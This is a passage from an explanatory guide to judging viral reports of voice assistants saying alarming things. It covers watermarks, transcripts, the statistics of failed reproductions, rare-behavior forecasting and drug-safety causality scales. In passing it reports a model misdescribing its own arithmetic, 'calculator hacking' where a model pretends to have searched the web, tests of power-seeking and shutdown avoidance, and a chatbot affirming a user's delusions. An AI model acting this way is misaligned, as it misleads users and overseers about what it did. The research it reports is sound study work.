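Anyone can check for these marks. OpenAI has a public page that accepts audio files, and Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says users can upload a clip to the Gemini chatbot and ask whether Google's AI made it. OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, gives a 60-second limit for audio and recommends checking the original file, since compression and conversion can weaken the signal.

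If the tool finds OpenAI's watermark in Dana's clip, somebody made at least some of the sound with OpenAI's tools. This would rule out a neighbor imitating the assistant, but it would not show that the recording is uncut or what came before it. Audio from the developer interface also carries the watermark, so a forger could write a script, have an OpenAI voice read it, and pass the same check.

A negative result means very little, because the conversation may have taken place before July 31 or the product may not be covered. OpenAI also warns that noise, editing or a very short clip can prevent detection. Independent tests suggest these are serious problems for audio watermarks in general. In *SoK*, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) subjected nine watermarks to 22 kinds of distortion, including being played aloud and re-recorded, and none survived all of them. SynthID was not among the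 nine, so it may be more robust. Recordings are also routinely stored and sent using denoisers and neural codecs, which compress sound and then regenerate it. Chernin and Fetaya (2026) note in *CRAW* that earlier watermarks fail when audio passes through either one.

European law may make such marks more common. The EU's AI Act requires companies to mark synthetic audio in a form that software can read, and according to Reed Smith, a law firm, systems already on the market in August had until December 2, 2026 to comply. However, the European Commission's guidelines (2026) mention exceptions for "real-time ephemeral interactive sessions". An investigator should therefore find out whether the company marks live speech before drawing conclusions from a missing mark.

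### Hearing what the caption says

An authentic, uncut recording can still mislead, because a caption changes what people hear. The effect is strongest when the speech is unclear. In *Speech Perception Without Traditional Speech Cues*, Remez, Rubin and colleagues (1981) replaced a recording of the sentence "Where were you a year ago?" with three whistling tones that followed the changing resonances of the voice. Most of the 18 listeners who knew nothing about the sound described things like science-fiction effects or electronic beeps, and only a couple recognized the sentence. In another group of 18, told to expect a sentence, about half wrote it down correctly.

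The sentence in that experiment was really there, but Vokey and Read (1985) showed in *Subliminal Messages* that people can also hear sentences that aren't. They were investigating the claim that rock records contained satanic messages that could be heard by playing the records backward. Listeners sorted reversed passages into five categories, such as nursery rhymes and satanic texts, and got about 19% right, no better than the 20% expected from guessing. The researchers then searched reversed readings for sounds that happened to resemble English, and found phrases such as "saw a girl with a weasel in her mouth". Most listeners heard these accidental phrases once they knew what to listen for.

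An assistant in a quiet room is much easier to understand than whistles or reversed speech, so a caption is unlikely to make people hear a clear "goodnight" as a threat. Captions have more effect on what people hear in muffled clips, breathing noises and voices that break down partway through a word. To check for this effect, someone can play the sound, without the picture or subtitles, to ten people who have not seen the post and have each of them write down what they hear before talking to the others. If the words are in dispute, another ten can listen with a harmless caption of similar length. If the first ten disagree and most of the second ten hear the harmless version, the recording can't establish that the assistant said the threatening one.

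### Transcripts and shared links

A transcript is easier to follow than unclear audio, but OpenAI describes its voice transcripts as "not verbatim records". They may differ from what the user or ChatGPT said, especially when people talk over each other, the room is noisy or the conversation moves quickly. A bedtime conversation with a small child could easily involve all three.

Speech recognition can also add words that nobody said. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested Whisper, an OpenAI recognition system, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were harmful in some way, for example by adding violence. One speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and the transcript added that he had killed a number of people. Inventions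 were more common in recordings with long stretches without speech. The tests are from 2023, and newer systems may well do better.

In a speech-to-speech product, recognition errors mainly affect the user's side, so they could also discredit an honest poster. If the transcript shows Dana asking for a scary voice, viewers will conclude that she staged the exchange, when she may only have yawned or spoken to the cat. A surprising prompt therefore needs the same check against the audio as a surprising answer. The transcript can still show what the conversation was about, roughly when it took place, and whether a ghost game came first, but it is weak evidence of exact wording, such as whether the assistant said "watching her" or "watching over her".

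A shared link is harder to fake than a screenshot because the text comes from OpenAI's server, but it may show very little of the conversation. OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* explains that a user can share a single response without the prompt. A link from a personal account also doesn't automatically include messages added later. OpenAI lists messages, images and uploaded files as content a link can include, but not audio, so viewers of a shared voice conversation should expect to read the transcript, including any transcription errors.

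It is less clear whether a shared conversation shows the user's saved memories and custom instructions. OpenAI says that shared links to scheduled tasks, a different feature, leave them out, but it makes no such statement about conversations. An investigator should check whether the link displays them and, if it doesn't, should not assume that the user had none. Replying to the shared conversation won't settle this, because ChatGPT creates a separate copy in the viewer's account, presumably with the viewer's own memory and settings. It is also wise to save the page promptly, since the link stops working if the poster deletes the conversation.

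### Asking the assistant what happened

Many clips end with the user demanding an explanation. Grok's explanation was its "evil twin", and Alexa's was something in its "environment". Such explanations are sampled like any other answer, so they aren't evidence about the cause, though viewers often treat them as confessions. The model has no access to the company's log or to the probabilities from which the product sampled the earlier sentence. If a background model or a safety filter was responsible, the voice model may have received no information about it.

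Models can misdescribe even simple operations they have just carried out. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal steps by which one of Anthropic's Claude models added 36 and 59. One set of steps estimated the size of the sum, while another worked out its last digit. The model correctly answered 95, but when the researchers asked how it had got there, it wrongly described adding the ones and carrying the 1, as people learn to do at school. A voice assistant's explanation of a remark it made at bedtime is much harder to check, because nobody outside the company has the internal steps to compare it with.

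Anyone can test whether the assistant apologizes for things it didn't say by saying goodnight on an account with an ordinary history, getting a polite reply, and then asking, "Why did you say you'd be watching her?" If it apologizes, the apology Dana received proves nothing. A denial would prove nothing either, because the sentence may have dropped out of the assistant's context or never entered it in the form she heard.

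The assistant's explanation can still provide a lead. If it mentions a ghost game, it makes sense to look for one in the saved memories and earlier turns, but only what is found there is evidence. The user's questions also become part of the context, so repeating an accusation five times can push the assistant into the sinister role the user suspects. Dana would have done better to save the conversation and then question the assistant, preferably in a different chat.

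## What does a failure to reproduce the behavior show?

Dana's forty imitators all got polite replies. How strongly this suggests that she made the story up depends on how often the assistant would give the answer she reported if she were telling the truth. It also depends on whether the imitators were testing the same system she had used.

### The chance of finding nothing

Let p be the probability that a single try produces the reported answer, so that a try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others, these probabilities multiply, and the chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)^n.

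Suppose p, the chance of hearing the reported answer on any one try, is 1 in 1,000. A tester then has a 96% chance of never hearing it in 40 tries, and an 82% chance of never hearing it in 200. To have a 95% chance of hearing it at least once, the tester needs 2,995 tries, the smallest n for which 0.999^n is at most 0.05. At 20 seconds a try, that would take nearly 17 hours.

A tester who has failed n times can use the formula to find how large p could still be. By convention, the upper limit is the p at which n straight failures would happen only 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the limit is about 3/n. Kaur (2026) applies this "rule of three" to safety tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* and traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The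 upper limit is about 7.5% after 40 failures and 1.5% after 200. Because this is only an upper limit, p could still be 1 in 100, 1 in a million or zero after 200 failures.

### What 200 failures do to a belief

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a report is true after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by a likelihood ratio. The ratio is the probability of the test result if the report is true, divided by its probability if the report is false. If the assistant never says such things, every attempt to reproduce them will fail, so the second probability is 1 and the ratio after n failures is (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds if the report is true. Someone who starts at even odds and thinks p is 1 in 1,000 has odds of 0.82 to 1 after 200 failures. That is a probability of 45%, only slightly below the initial 50%.

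| How often the answer comes up if the report is true | Chance that 200 tries find nothing | Belief after 200 failures, starting from 50% | Tries needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.0035% | 0.0035% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 12% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 45% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 49.5% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.98% | 49.995% | about 3 million |

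If the behavior occurs in 1 in 20 attempts, the same 200 failures nearly rule the report out. A few dozen failures are therefore strong evidence against a poster's claim that the assistant "does this all the time", provided that the testers used the poster's settings.

Usually nobody knows p, so failures to reproduce the behavior are mainly evidence about how often it happens. Suppose a viewer thinks that, if Dana's report is true, p is equally likely to be 1 in 20 or 1 in 1,000. Two hundred failures then lower the viewer's confidence in the report from 50% to 29%, and almost all of that 29% is for the case where p is 1 in 1,000.

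One success can be much stronger evidence than a long run of failures. As Kaur points out, reproducing an output once shows that the system can produce it, while no number of failures can show that it can't. But the test must not lead the assistant. If a tester tells it to be creepy at bedtime, it may produce something like Dana's sentence nine times out of ten, whether or not she invented hers. Because that result is equally likely either way, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind about her report.

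### Rare answers and large audiences

A product that has ten million conversations a day and gives an alarming answer in one out of a million will give about ten such answers a day. A day without one will occur about once in sixty years. Most of the ten users will probably ignore the answer or not hear it, but if one answer happens to mention a sleeping child, people will share that one.

Even if the behavior occurs only once in a million conversations, it could have happened to Dana. Nobody chose her in advance, and viewers know about her only because she is the person it happened to. The clip doesn't mean that viewers' own phones are likely to do the same, because it is the most shocking of millions of conversations, not a typical one.

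Large audiences also include pranksters. Suppose that each day one of the ten affected users posts about the answer, and one prankster posts an equally convincing fake. A viewer who comes across one of these posts should start at even odds that it is genuine. If the answer were a hundred times rarer, there would be one genuine post for every hundred fakes, and the viewer should start at about 1%. So a very small p makes failed reproductions very weak evidence against a report, but it also makes the report less believable to begin with, and a defender of Dana has to account for both effects.

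### One product, many probabilities

The probability p of saying the sentence can differ between copies of the assistant, though so far it has been a single number. In the invented figures for Dana's goodnight, "watching" had a probability of 0.001 without the ghost-story note and 0.30 with it. Someone without the note would need 2,995 tries for a 95% chance of hearing the word, while nine would be enough on Dana's account.

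If one account in 1,000 has such a note, the word comes up about once in 770 goodnights across all accounts. A company that tested a random sample could correctly report that average without learning that a few families hear the sentence every few nights.

Kaur argues that a harm rate depends on both the model and the test, including how testers try to bring out the behavior, what they count as harm, and how they draw their samples. For a voice product, much of the variation comes from settings that users rarely think about. OpenAI says that the voice options in ChatGPT can depend on the user's plan, workspace, region, app version and parental controls. Live can also draw on any apps the user has connected. Background noise, overlapping speech, the network and the microphone settings can affect the audio the assistant receives.

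Model versions also change. Husk's September clip came from GPT-Live-1. Anyone who asks ChatGPT Live about the letters in "seventeen" now is testing a version of its successor, GPT-Live-1.1, and a correct answer would not show that Husk's clip was misleading. Smaller updates may have no visible version number. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers measured how often 20 kinds of misbehavior occurred in ChatGPT's text conversations. For a typical kind, the rate varied more during a single model's time in service than between that model and the next. Changes to the hidden instructions may account for part of this variation, but users would not have seen those changes either.

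The voice model also occasionally hands a question to the stronger text model, so two people with identical settings can ask the same question and be testing different models. If the models have different chances of going wrong, p is an average of the two chances, weighted by how often the hand-off happens.

All this undermines the assumption in (1 − p)^n that the attempts are independent. Forty strangers without the ghost-story note share the condition that makes the sentence rare, so their attempts are closer to one test of an ordinary account than to forty tests of Dana's. Repeating the question forty times in one conversation has a different flaw, because each polite reply becomes part of the context and makes another more likely.

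### Retrying, rebuilding and replaying

People use "reproduce" for three procedures of very different strength. Retrying means saying the same words to the product again. Rebuilding means first recreating the reported context, with the same persona, memory, mode and earlier turns. Replaying means the company runs the input it stored at the time through the same version of the model. Dana's imitators were retrying, as were the Android Authority staff who couldn't get their own Echos to make the breathing noises. The report of those noises turned out to be genuine.

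In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI systems vary from run to run, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) distinguish the sources of that variation. A system that samples its answers uses a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random but is determined by a starting number called the seed. With the same seed, model, context and numerical environment, the model produces the same output. But fixing the seed doesn't stop a web page from changing or a database from returning something new, so a faithful replay also needs the original tool results. If Dana's baby camera sent a notice at bedtime, a replay without that notice would test different conditions.

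Small errors in recreating the original conditions can change the result a lot, even when the company that built the product runs the test. To forecast how often a newer model would misbehave after release, Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had the newer model write the next reply. One behavior was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attributed most of their large errors to differences between the test system and the live one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An outsider who has to guess at Dana's hidden instructions is in a much worse position than OpenAI was.

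Even a perfect copy of the input may not produce the same answer, because rounding errors vary with the server's load. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Thinking Machines showed that a server returns exactly the same results when it receives exactly the same group of requests, so the main cause is not chips finishing parallel work in an unpredictable order, as many engineers had thought.

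This kind of variation probably explains few shocking answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several models, chips and group sizes, and reported that the effect was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. If "watching" has a probability of 0.001, a busy server will hardly change that, and ordinary sampling is a much likelier reason why Dana heard it and others didn't. On the account with the ghost-story note, where the probability is 0.30, server load could make a noticeable difference.

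Engineers can remove the variation, but the software then runs more slowly. In a speed test by Thinking Machines, a thousand requests took 26 seconds with the usual software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the repeatable software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how an open-source program for running language models gained a repeatable mode that also works when sampling is on. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that most requests don't need repeatability and proposes switching it on only for those that do, such as safety audits, so that the slowdown grows with the share of such requests. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact repetition is a "tractable engineering problem" and not a fundamental limit.

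These results are for text models, and they are more useful for a planned audit than for an old complaint. If the company served Dana's conversation with ordinary software, a repeatable replay will give the same answer every time, but it may not be the answer she heard. The company could not have known in advance that her goodnight would justify the extra resources needed to make the original answer repeatable.

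Whoever has the stored context does not need to get the identical answer again, however. They can replay the moment a thousand times and count how often the behavior appears. Even that may be unnecessary, because multiplying the model's probabilities for each token in a sentence gives the chance of that exact sentence. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this shortcut for text in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, and it takes a single run of the model. In a cascade, it could show within seconds whether Dana's sentence had a one-in-four or a one-in-a-billion chance in her context. The calculation would be harder for a speech-to-speech model, which can speak the same words in countless slightly different ways, each with its own probability.

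### Forecasting rare behavior from small samples

A company can't rely on trying a few thousand prompts to find one-in-a-million answers before millions of people hear them. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, got more information from prompts that appear harmless by measuring the probability that each would produce the bad output, rather than just recording whether it did. Most of the probabilities were tiny, but some were much larger than others, and the largest grew in a regular way as the researchers looked at more prompts.

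The following example of the extrapolation uses invented numbers. Suppose that among a thousand prompts, the top 1% have at least a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing the bad output, and the top 0.1% have at least a 1 in 10^4 chance. Moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that the exponent shrinks by another third with each further factor of ten. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have an exponent of about 2.7, or a chance of 1 in 460, and the worst in 100,000 an exponent of about 1.8, or a chance of 1 in 60. A company could use this method to anticipate a serious failure without having seen one. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest-scoring prompts in each sample.

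The researchers used 900 prompts asking for help in making dangerous substances to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. They also tested 100,000 sets of hidden instructions that gave the model various jobs and personalities. They forecast how likely the model would be to choose options such as seeking power or avoiding a shutdown under the worst set. Those forecasts were also fairly accurate, though the test used artificial multiple-choice questions. This test is the closest to the problem of personas, because the question stayed the same and only the instructions changed.

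The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the real ones. If no test account has a family's ghost game in its memory, the forecast will not cover accounts that do. Williams and colleagues partly avoid this problem by starting from about 1.3 million real conversations across four releases. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. But they acknowledge that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. By the formula above, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

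They also tested a version that outsiders could use, starting from 100,000 conversations in WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is surprisingly good for such old data. But WildChat consists of typed text, so it would not include unclear speech, such as a goodnight mumbled in a noisy bedroom.

For still rarer events, Parulekar and Liu (2026) split one improbable event into a chain of likelier ones in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. A one-in-a-million event might consist of six stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance of following from the one before. The researchers estimate each stage separately and multiply the results. They worked on probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, in tiny models of one to four layers, and only for the choice of a single token. Older methods that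 search through possible inputs often gave an estimate of exactly zero for events that do happen. Forty people trying to reproduce a behavior on their phones are doing a cruder version of that search, so they could also find nothing even if the behavior is real.

### Changing one setting at a time

An outsider can't apply these forecasting methods to a finished voice product, but can often do a careful rebuild. A reasonable protocol has six steps.

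1. Before the first try, write down which answers will count, how many tries there will be, and the product's mode, plan, app version and persona. Otherwise it is tempting to count "sleep tight, I'm here" as a success once the evening has become boring.
2. Start with the fullest possible copy of the reported context. The best place is the reporter's own account and device, which makes the test similar to what drug-safety assessors call rechallenge. Save the original conversation first.
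3. Play a recording of the same spoken prompt from the same distance, and start a new conversation for each try. Check that the product has not saved earlier tries to its memory.
4. If the behavior appears, change one setting, such as switching memory off, and run the same number of tries. Restore that setting before changing the next.
5. Alternate between the two versions instead of finishing one and then starting the other. If the company updates the product halfway through, the update will affect both.
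6. Give the recordings to someone who does not know which setting produced which, and publish every try, including the failures.

Suppose Dana's sentence appears in 6 of 20 tries on her account and in none of 20 after she deletes the ghost-story note. If the note made no difference and the true rate stayed at 30%, 20 failures in a row would happen less than once in a thousand times. The note is very probably part of the cause.

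It matters whether a tester adds settings to a bare account or removes them from the full setup, because some settings may work only in combination. Suppose the sentence appears only with both the ghost-story note and a playful persona. A tester who tries each alone on a bare account will find nothing, but removing either from the full setup will make the sentence disappear. If the note and the baby-camera notice are each sufficient by themselves, however, removing one changes little, and the tester has to remove both.

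This protocol works when the full reconstruction produces the behavior at least once in every ten or twenty tries. If the behavior appears once in 1,000 tries, each comparison would take thousands of tries, which only the company could realistically run. If the reconstruction never produces the behavior, testers can report only an upper limit on its rate under the settings tested, such as "less than 15% on this account, in this mode, on this date" after 20 tries, and can't conclude that the original report was false.

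### The BBC's talking rabbit

Few investigators of viral clips can run the original conversation themselves, but the BBC did in November 2026. *AI teddy for three-year-olds gave unprompted self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that a BBC Wales reporter tested Doubao, a £75 plush toy sold in the UK as My Baby Bunny for children as young as three, by asking it how babies are made. According to *AI Stuffy Says 'I Can't Help With Killing You' Completely Unprompted* (Gach, 2026), the toy explained where babies come from and what sperm is, then declined to go into "explicit sexual details". When the reporter asked what "sexual" meant, it replied, "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. I can't help with killing you." It then advised her to phone for emergency help and keep away from objects that could injure her. She replied that she had not brought up self-harm, and the toy apologized.

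This is much better evidence that the exchange happened than most viral reports provide. The reporter set up the test, knew what she had said beforehand, and had no child or prankster in the conversation. Both headlines call the reply "unprompted", which is fair in that she had not mentioned self-harm, but the earlier turns were far from ordinary bedtime talk and may have affected the reply.

The test falls well short of what the protocol requires to identify a cause. None of the coverage mentions the reporter repeating the question, in the same conversation or a new one. Stan writes that the toy appeared to mishear her, and Gach writes that it often misunderstood. Mishearing is a good guess, since the toy could plausibly have heard "sexual" as "suicidal", which would explain the reply. But a safety filter might instead have reacted to several questions about sex and played the wrong warning.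 Grem, a toy from the American company Curio that the BBC also tested, steered sensitive questions toward adults. That comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the two toys differ in microphone, model, hidden instructions and filter.

The test gives some evidence of frequency, which a viral clip rarely does. If the toy gave such replies once in a million questions, a reporter who asked fifty would have had a 1 in 20,000 chance of hearing one. The rate in conversations like hers is probably far higher than one in a million, even allowing for other journalists who tested toys, found nothing and published nothing. A more exact estimate would require knowing how many questions she asked. If she asked twenty, for example, one bad reply would be compatible with any rate from about 1 in 800 to 1 in 4.

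The BBC also had a family try both toys, and Ancsy (2026), in *„Nem tudok segíteni a megölésedben*, reports that the children got no dangerous replies. That is a little reassuring about everyday play, but it is hardly evidence against the reporter's result unless the children asked similar questions. Even then, a few failures to reproduce it would rule out only a high rate of dangerous replies.

The BBC asked the website that sold the toy, people in the industry and several possible manufacturers, but could not find out who makes it, so nobody is available to replay the conversation. Anyone with the same toy could still run a useful rebuild in an afternoon by playing a recording of the last question twenty times in new conversations and twenty times after the three earlier questions. If the toy talks about killing in both sets, mishearing becomes the more likely explanation, and the tester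 can check it by playing a clearer recording. If the toy does so only after the earlier questions, something in the conversation is contributing. Forty polite answers would not disprove the BBC's report, but they would put the rate for that toy on that day below about 7.5%.

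## How do drug-safety assessors judge a single report?

Drug-safety assessors often judge reports of events that nobody can repeat. A patient takes a medicine, something bad happens, and an assessor who has never met the patient has to decide how likely the medicine is to have caused it. Assessors call this judgment a causality assessment. It is part of pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for harmful effects, particularly after they go on sale.

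Single reports matter because trials miss rare reactions. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, note that studies done before a drug's approval generally have no more than 3,000 participants. By the rule of three, even if none of the 3,000 has a reaction, it could still affect up to about 1 in 1,000 patients.

### What makes a report valid

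A valid report needs at least an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug and an adverse event, according to the *PV Glossary* from Qinecsa, a drug-safety company. The adverse event can be anything harmful that happened after the patient received the drug, whether or not the drug caused it.

A valid report only gives an assessor enough to start with. Suppose a doctor reports that a 40-year-old patient took an antibiotic and got a rash. The report has all four elements, but the rash might have started before the first tablet. The assessor can ask follow-up questions about the dates, the dose, any other medicines, and whether the rash cleared up. Balendran and colleagues also mention the batch number, which would help if the problem was a contaminated production run.

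### Dechallenge and rechallenge

A dechallenge means stopping the drug to see whether the event goes away. If a patient's rash fades three days after her last tablet, that suggests the drug caused it, though many rashes fade anyway. A rechallenge means giving the drug again. If the rash returns within a day, coincidence is a much less likely explanation, because it would have to happen twice.

Giving the drug again, called a rechallenge, can still mislead, because a patient who fears the tablet may start to itch when she sees it. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, point out that a rechallenge is stronger evidence if the patient doesn't know she is getting the drug again, or if doctors compare it with a placebo. Doctors usually shouldn't try a rechallenge after a dangerous reaction, so assessors often have to judge a report without one.

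### Categories and points

The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which analyzes side-effect reports from around the world, use six categories called the WHO-UMC system. In the table, "certain" and "probable" follow *Adverse Reaction Reporting* (2013) by Medsafe, New Zealand's medicines regulator. "Possible", "unlikely" and "unassessable" follow *Safety Profile of Thread-Embedding Acupuncture*, a review that applied the system to acupuncture trials.

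| Category | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no other disease or drug explains the event; it improved after withdrawal and, if a rechallenge was appropriate, came back; it is a recognizable effect of the drug or a clearly identifiable clinical event |
| Probable/likely | Plausible timing; other causes are unlikely; it improved after withdrawal |
| Possible | Reasonable timing, but other causes could also explain the event |
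| Unlikely | Weak connection in time, and nothing else to support the drug as the cause |
| Conditional/unclassified | The assessor needs more data before choosing a category |
| Unassessable/unclassifiable | Too little information to judge |

Two careful people can disagree about whether another cause is "unlikely". Naranjo, Busto and colleagues tried to reduce such disagreements with ten scored questions in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (1981). An answer of "don't know" always gets 0 points.

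| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Are there previous conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| 2. Did the event appear after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or took a specific antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| 4. Did it reappear when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| 5. Could other causes have produced it on their own? | −1 | +2 |
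| 6. Did it reappear with a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
| 7. Did tests find a toxic concentration of the drug in blood or other fluids? | +1 | 0 |
| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose, or milder at a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| 9. Had the patient reacted similarly to the same or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| 10. Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 |

The total ranges from −4 to 13. According to Medical Algorithms' *adverse drug reaction probability scale*, 9 or more means definite, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful. Suppose the antibiotic is known to cause rashes (+1), the rash came after the first tablet (+2) and faded when the patient stopped taking it (+1), nothing else explains the rash (+2), and her doctor saw it (+1). The total is 7, so the reaction is probable. If the rash came back when she took the antibiotic again (+2), the total would be 9 and the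 reaction would be definite.

### How well assessors agree

Naranjo and colleagues tested the scale on 63 suspected reactions described in medical journals. Two physicians and four pharmacists first used written definitions to sort the cases into definite, probable, possible and doubtful. Pairs of assessors agreed on about half of the cases on average. Six weeks later, the assessors graded the same cases in a new order using the scale's ten questions, and each pair agreed on 83% to 92% of them. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from at most 0.4 to between 0.69 and 0.86.

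Most of the remaining disagreement came from question 5, on alternative causes, which the pharmacists were more likely to answer "don't know". Changing the answer from "yes" to "no" adds three points, which can raise the rating from "possible" to "probable".

Naranjo and colleagues acknowledge that assessors who agree "could also all be wrong". They had no independent way to find out which events the drugs had caused, so they compared the scale with the consensus of three experts, all of whom had co-written the paper.

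The two systems can also give different results for the same reports. In *A multi-center cross-sectional study of Chinese Herbal Medicine-Drug adverse reactions*, a committee of three in Singapore graded 18 reports with both. With the WHO categories, the committee called 12 unlikely, 5 possible and 1 likely. On the Naranjo scale, it called 12 possible and 6 doubtful, so at least six reports were both "unlikely" and "possible". The Naranjo scale gives an event 2 points just for happening after the patient took the drug, which makes it "possible" unless something counts against it.

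### Anecdotes that are proof on their own

Aronson and Hauben argue that a few individual reports are convincing even if the patient never takes the drug again and no second patient is reported. One of their examples involves triamterene, a diuretic. If a laboratory finds that a patient's kidney stone consists mostly or entirely of triamterene, the drug must have caused the stone or at least played a major part, because the stone could not have formed without it. A trace of triamterene is much weaker evidence, since the drug may have settled on an existing stone.

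Aronson and Hauben describe three other kinds of conclusive report. In the first, the injury has a distinctive place or pattern, such as a mouth ulcer where someone applied aspirin. In the second, a physical test demonstrates the reaction in that patient. In the third, an infection matches a microbe in the product. These reports don't establish how common the reaction is, and Aronson and Hauben accept that measuring the risk would take further studies.

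### Proposals for AI

Nobody appears to have published an equivalent of the Naranjo or WHO-UMC scale for chatbot harms. Research combining the two subjects has mostly used language models to grade drug reports. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) compared a team of AI agents with human assessors on 215 reports containing 1,562 drug-event pairs, about seven per report. A junior assessor scored the pairs, writing down a reason for each answer, and a senior expert reviewed the scores.

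Balendran and colleagues come closest to applying these methods to AI, mainly AI used in medicine, though they don't assign points or adapt the categories. They suggest repeating an error under different conditions, as in a rechallenge, and running ablation studies, which remove or change one component at a time to find the one responsible. They also warn that automatic logs can leave out the circumstances. Even a perfect log of Dana's call, for example, might not show that she was putting a child to bed.

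Other proposals avoid the question of cause. *Digital Adverse Events* proposes its title as a term for harmful outcomes that follow chatbot use, from emotional dependence to psychosis, and explicitly does not assume that the chatbot caused them. None of the studies reviewed in *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* defined what would count as an adverse event for a mental health chatbot.

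One psychiatric case shows how hard it can be to interpret an accidental rechallenge. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe, after sleepless nights with ChatGPT, that she could talk to her dead brother. The delusions cleared up in the hospital, where she took antipsychotics and stopped her prescription stimulant. They returned three months later, after she had gone back to ChatGPT. An assessor could answer "yes" to question 4. But the woman had also stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while traveling, and ChatGPT had moved her from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The second set of delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement.

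The chat logs are better evidence than the relapse. They show that before her first hospital stay, ChatGPT told her she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". This makes it quite plausible that the chatbot contributed to her illness, though we can't tell from the logs whether she would have become ill without it.

People who compile AI incidents often handle missing information very differently from drug assessors. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) assumes the worst case when it is unclear whether anyone was harmed. It codes an incident in which a chatbot convinced its user to euthanize a dog as if the decision had been wrong and the user had suffered significantly. Assuming the worst may be reasonable for deciding which dangers deserve attention, but a drug assessor who knew so little would probably choose "unassessable". The OECD entry on the Tesla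 has a similar problem, since it finds harm in an exchange that nobody verified.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public incident databases lack the activity logs and system details that analysts need to find causes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children but makes no causal claims because the accounts vary so much in detail.

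### An illustrative scale for voice products

The four elements of a valid report are easy to adapt. The patient becomes the user who had the conversation, and the reporter becomes someone who heard or recorded it and will answer questions. The suspect drug becomes the product, with its mode, version and persona, and the adverse event becomes the reported words and what came before them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) has a form with fields for many of these details, including the model version and connections to other systems. A patient can read a drug's batch number off the box, but many users couldn't fill in the model version.

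Farah Nasser's report about Grok and Christine Hosterman's about Alexa+ are valid because each has a named witness, a known user and product, and a quoted sentence. An anonymous repost of Dana's clip would not be valid until someone found Dana.

The next table adapts Naranjo's questions and keeps their original point values. It is only an illustration, and nobody has tested whether its totals mean anything. For Grok, the suspected cause is the Gork persona. For Alexa+, it is Show and Tell, the camera feature that Amazon blamed.

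| Question for a voice product | Yes | No | Grok in the Tesla | Alexa+ and the skirt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Has anyone already confirmed that the suspect causes this? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Did the words come after the suspect became active? | +2 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| 3. Did the behavior stop when someone switched the suspect off? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Did it return when someone rebuilt the context? | +2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
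| 5. Could a hoax, a mishearing, earlier instructions or another component explain the report? | −1 | +2 | −1 | +2 |
| 6. Did it appear in a control test without the suspect? | −1 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Do the company's records show the suspect at work? | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| 8. Did it get worse with more of the suspect, such as a cruder persona? | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
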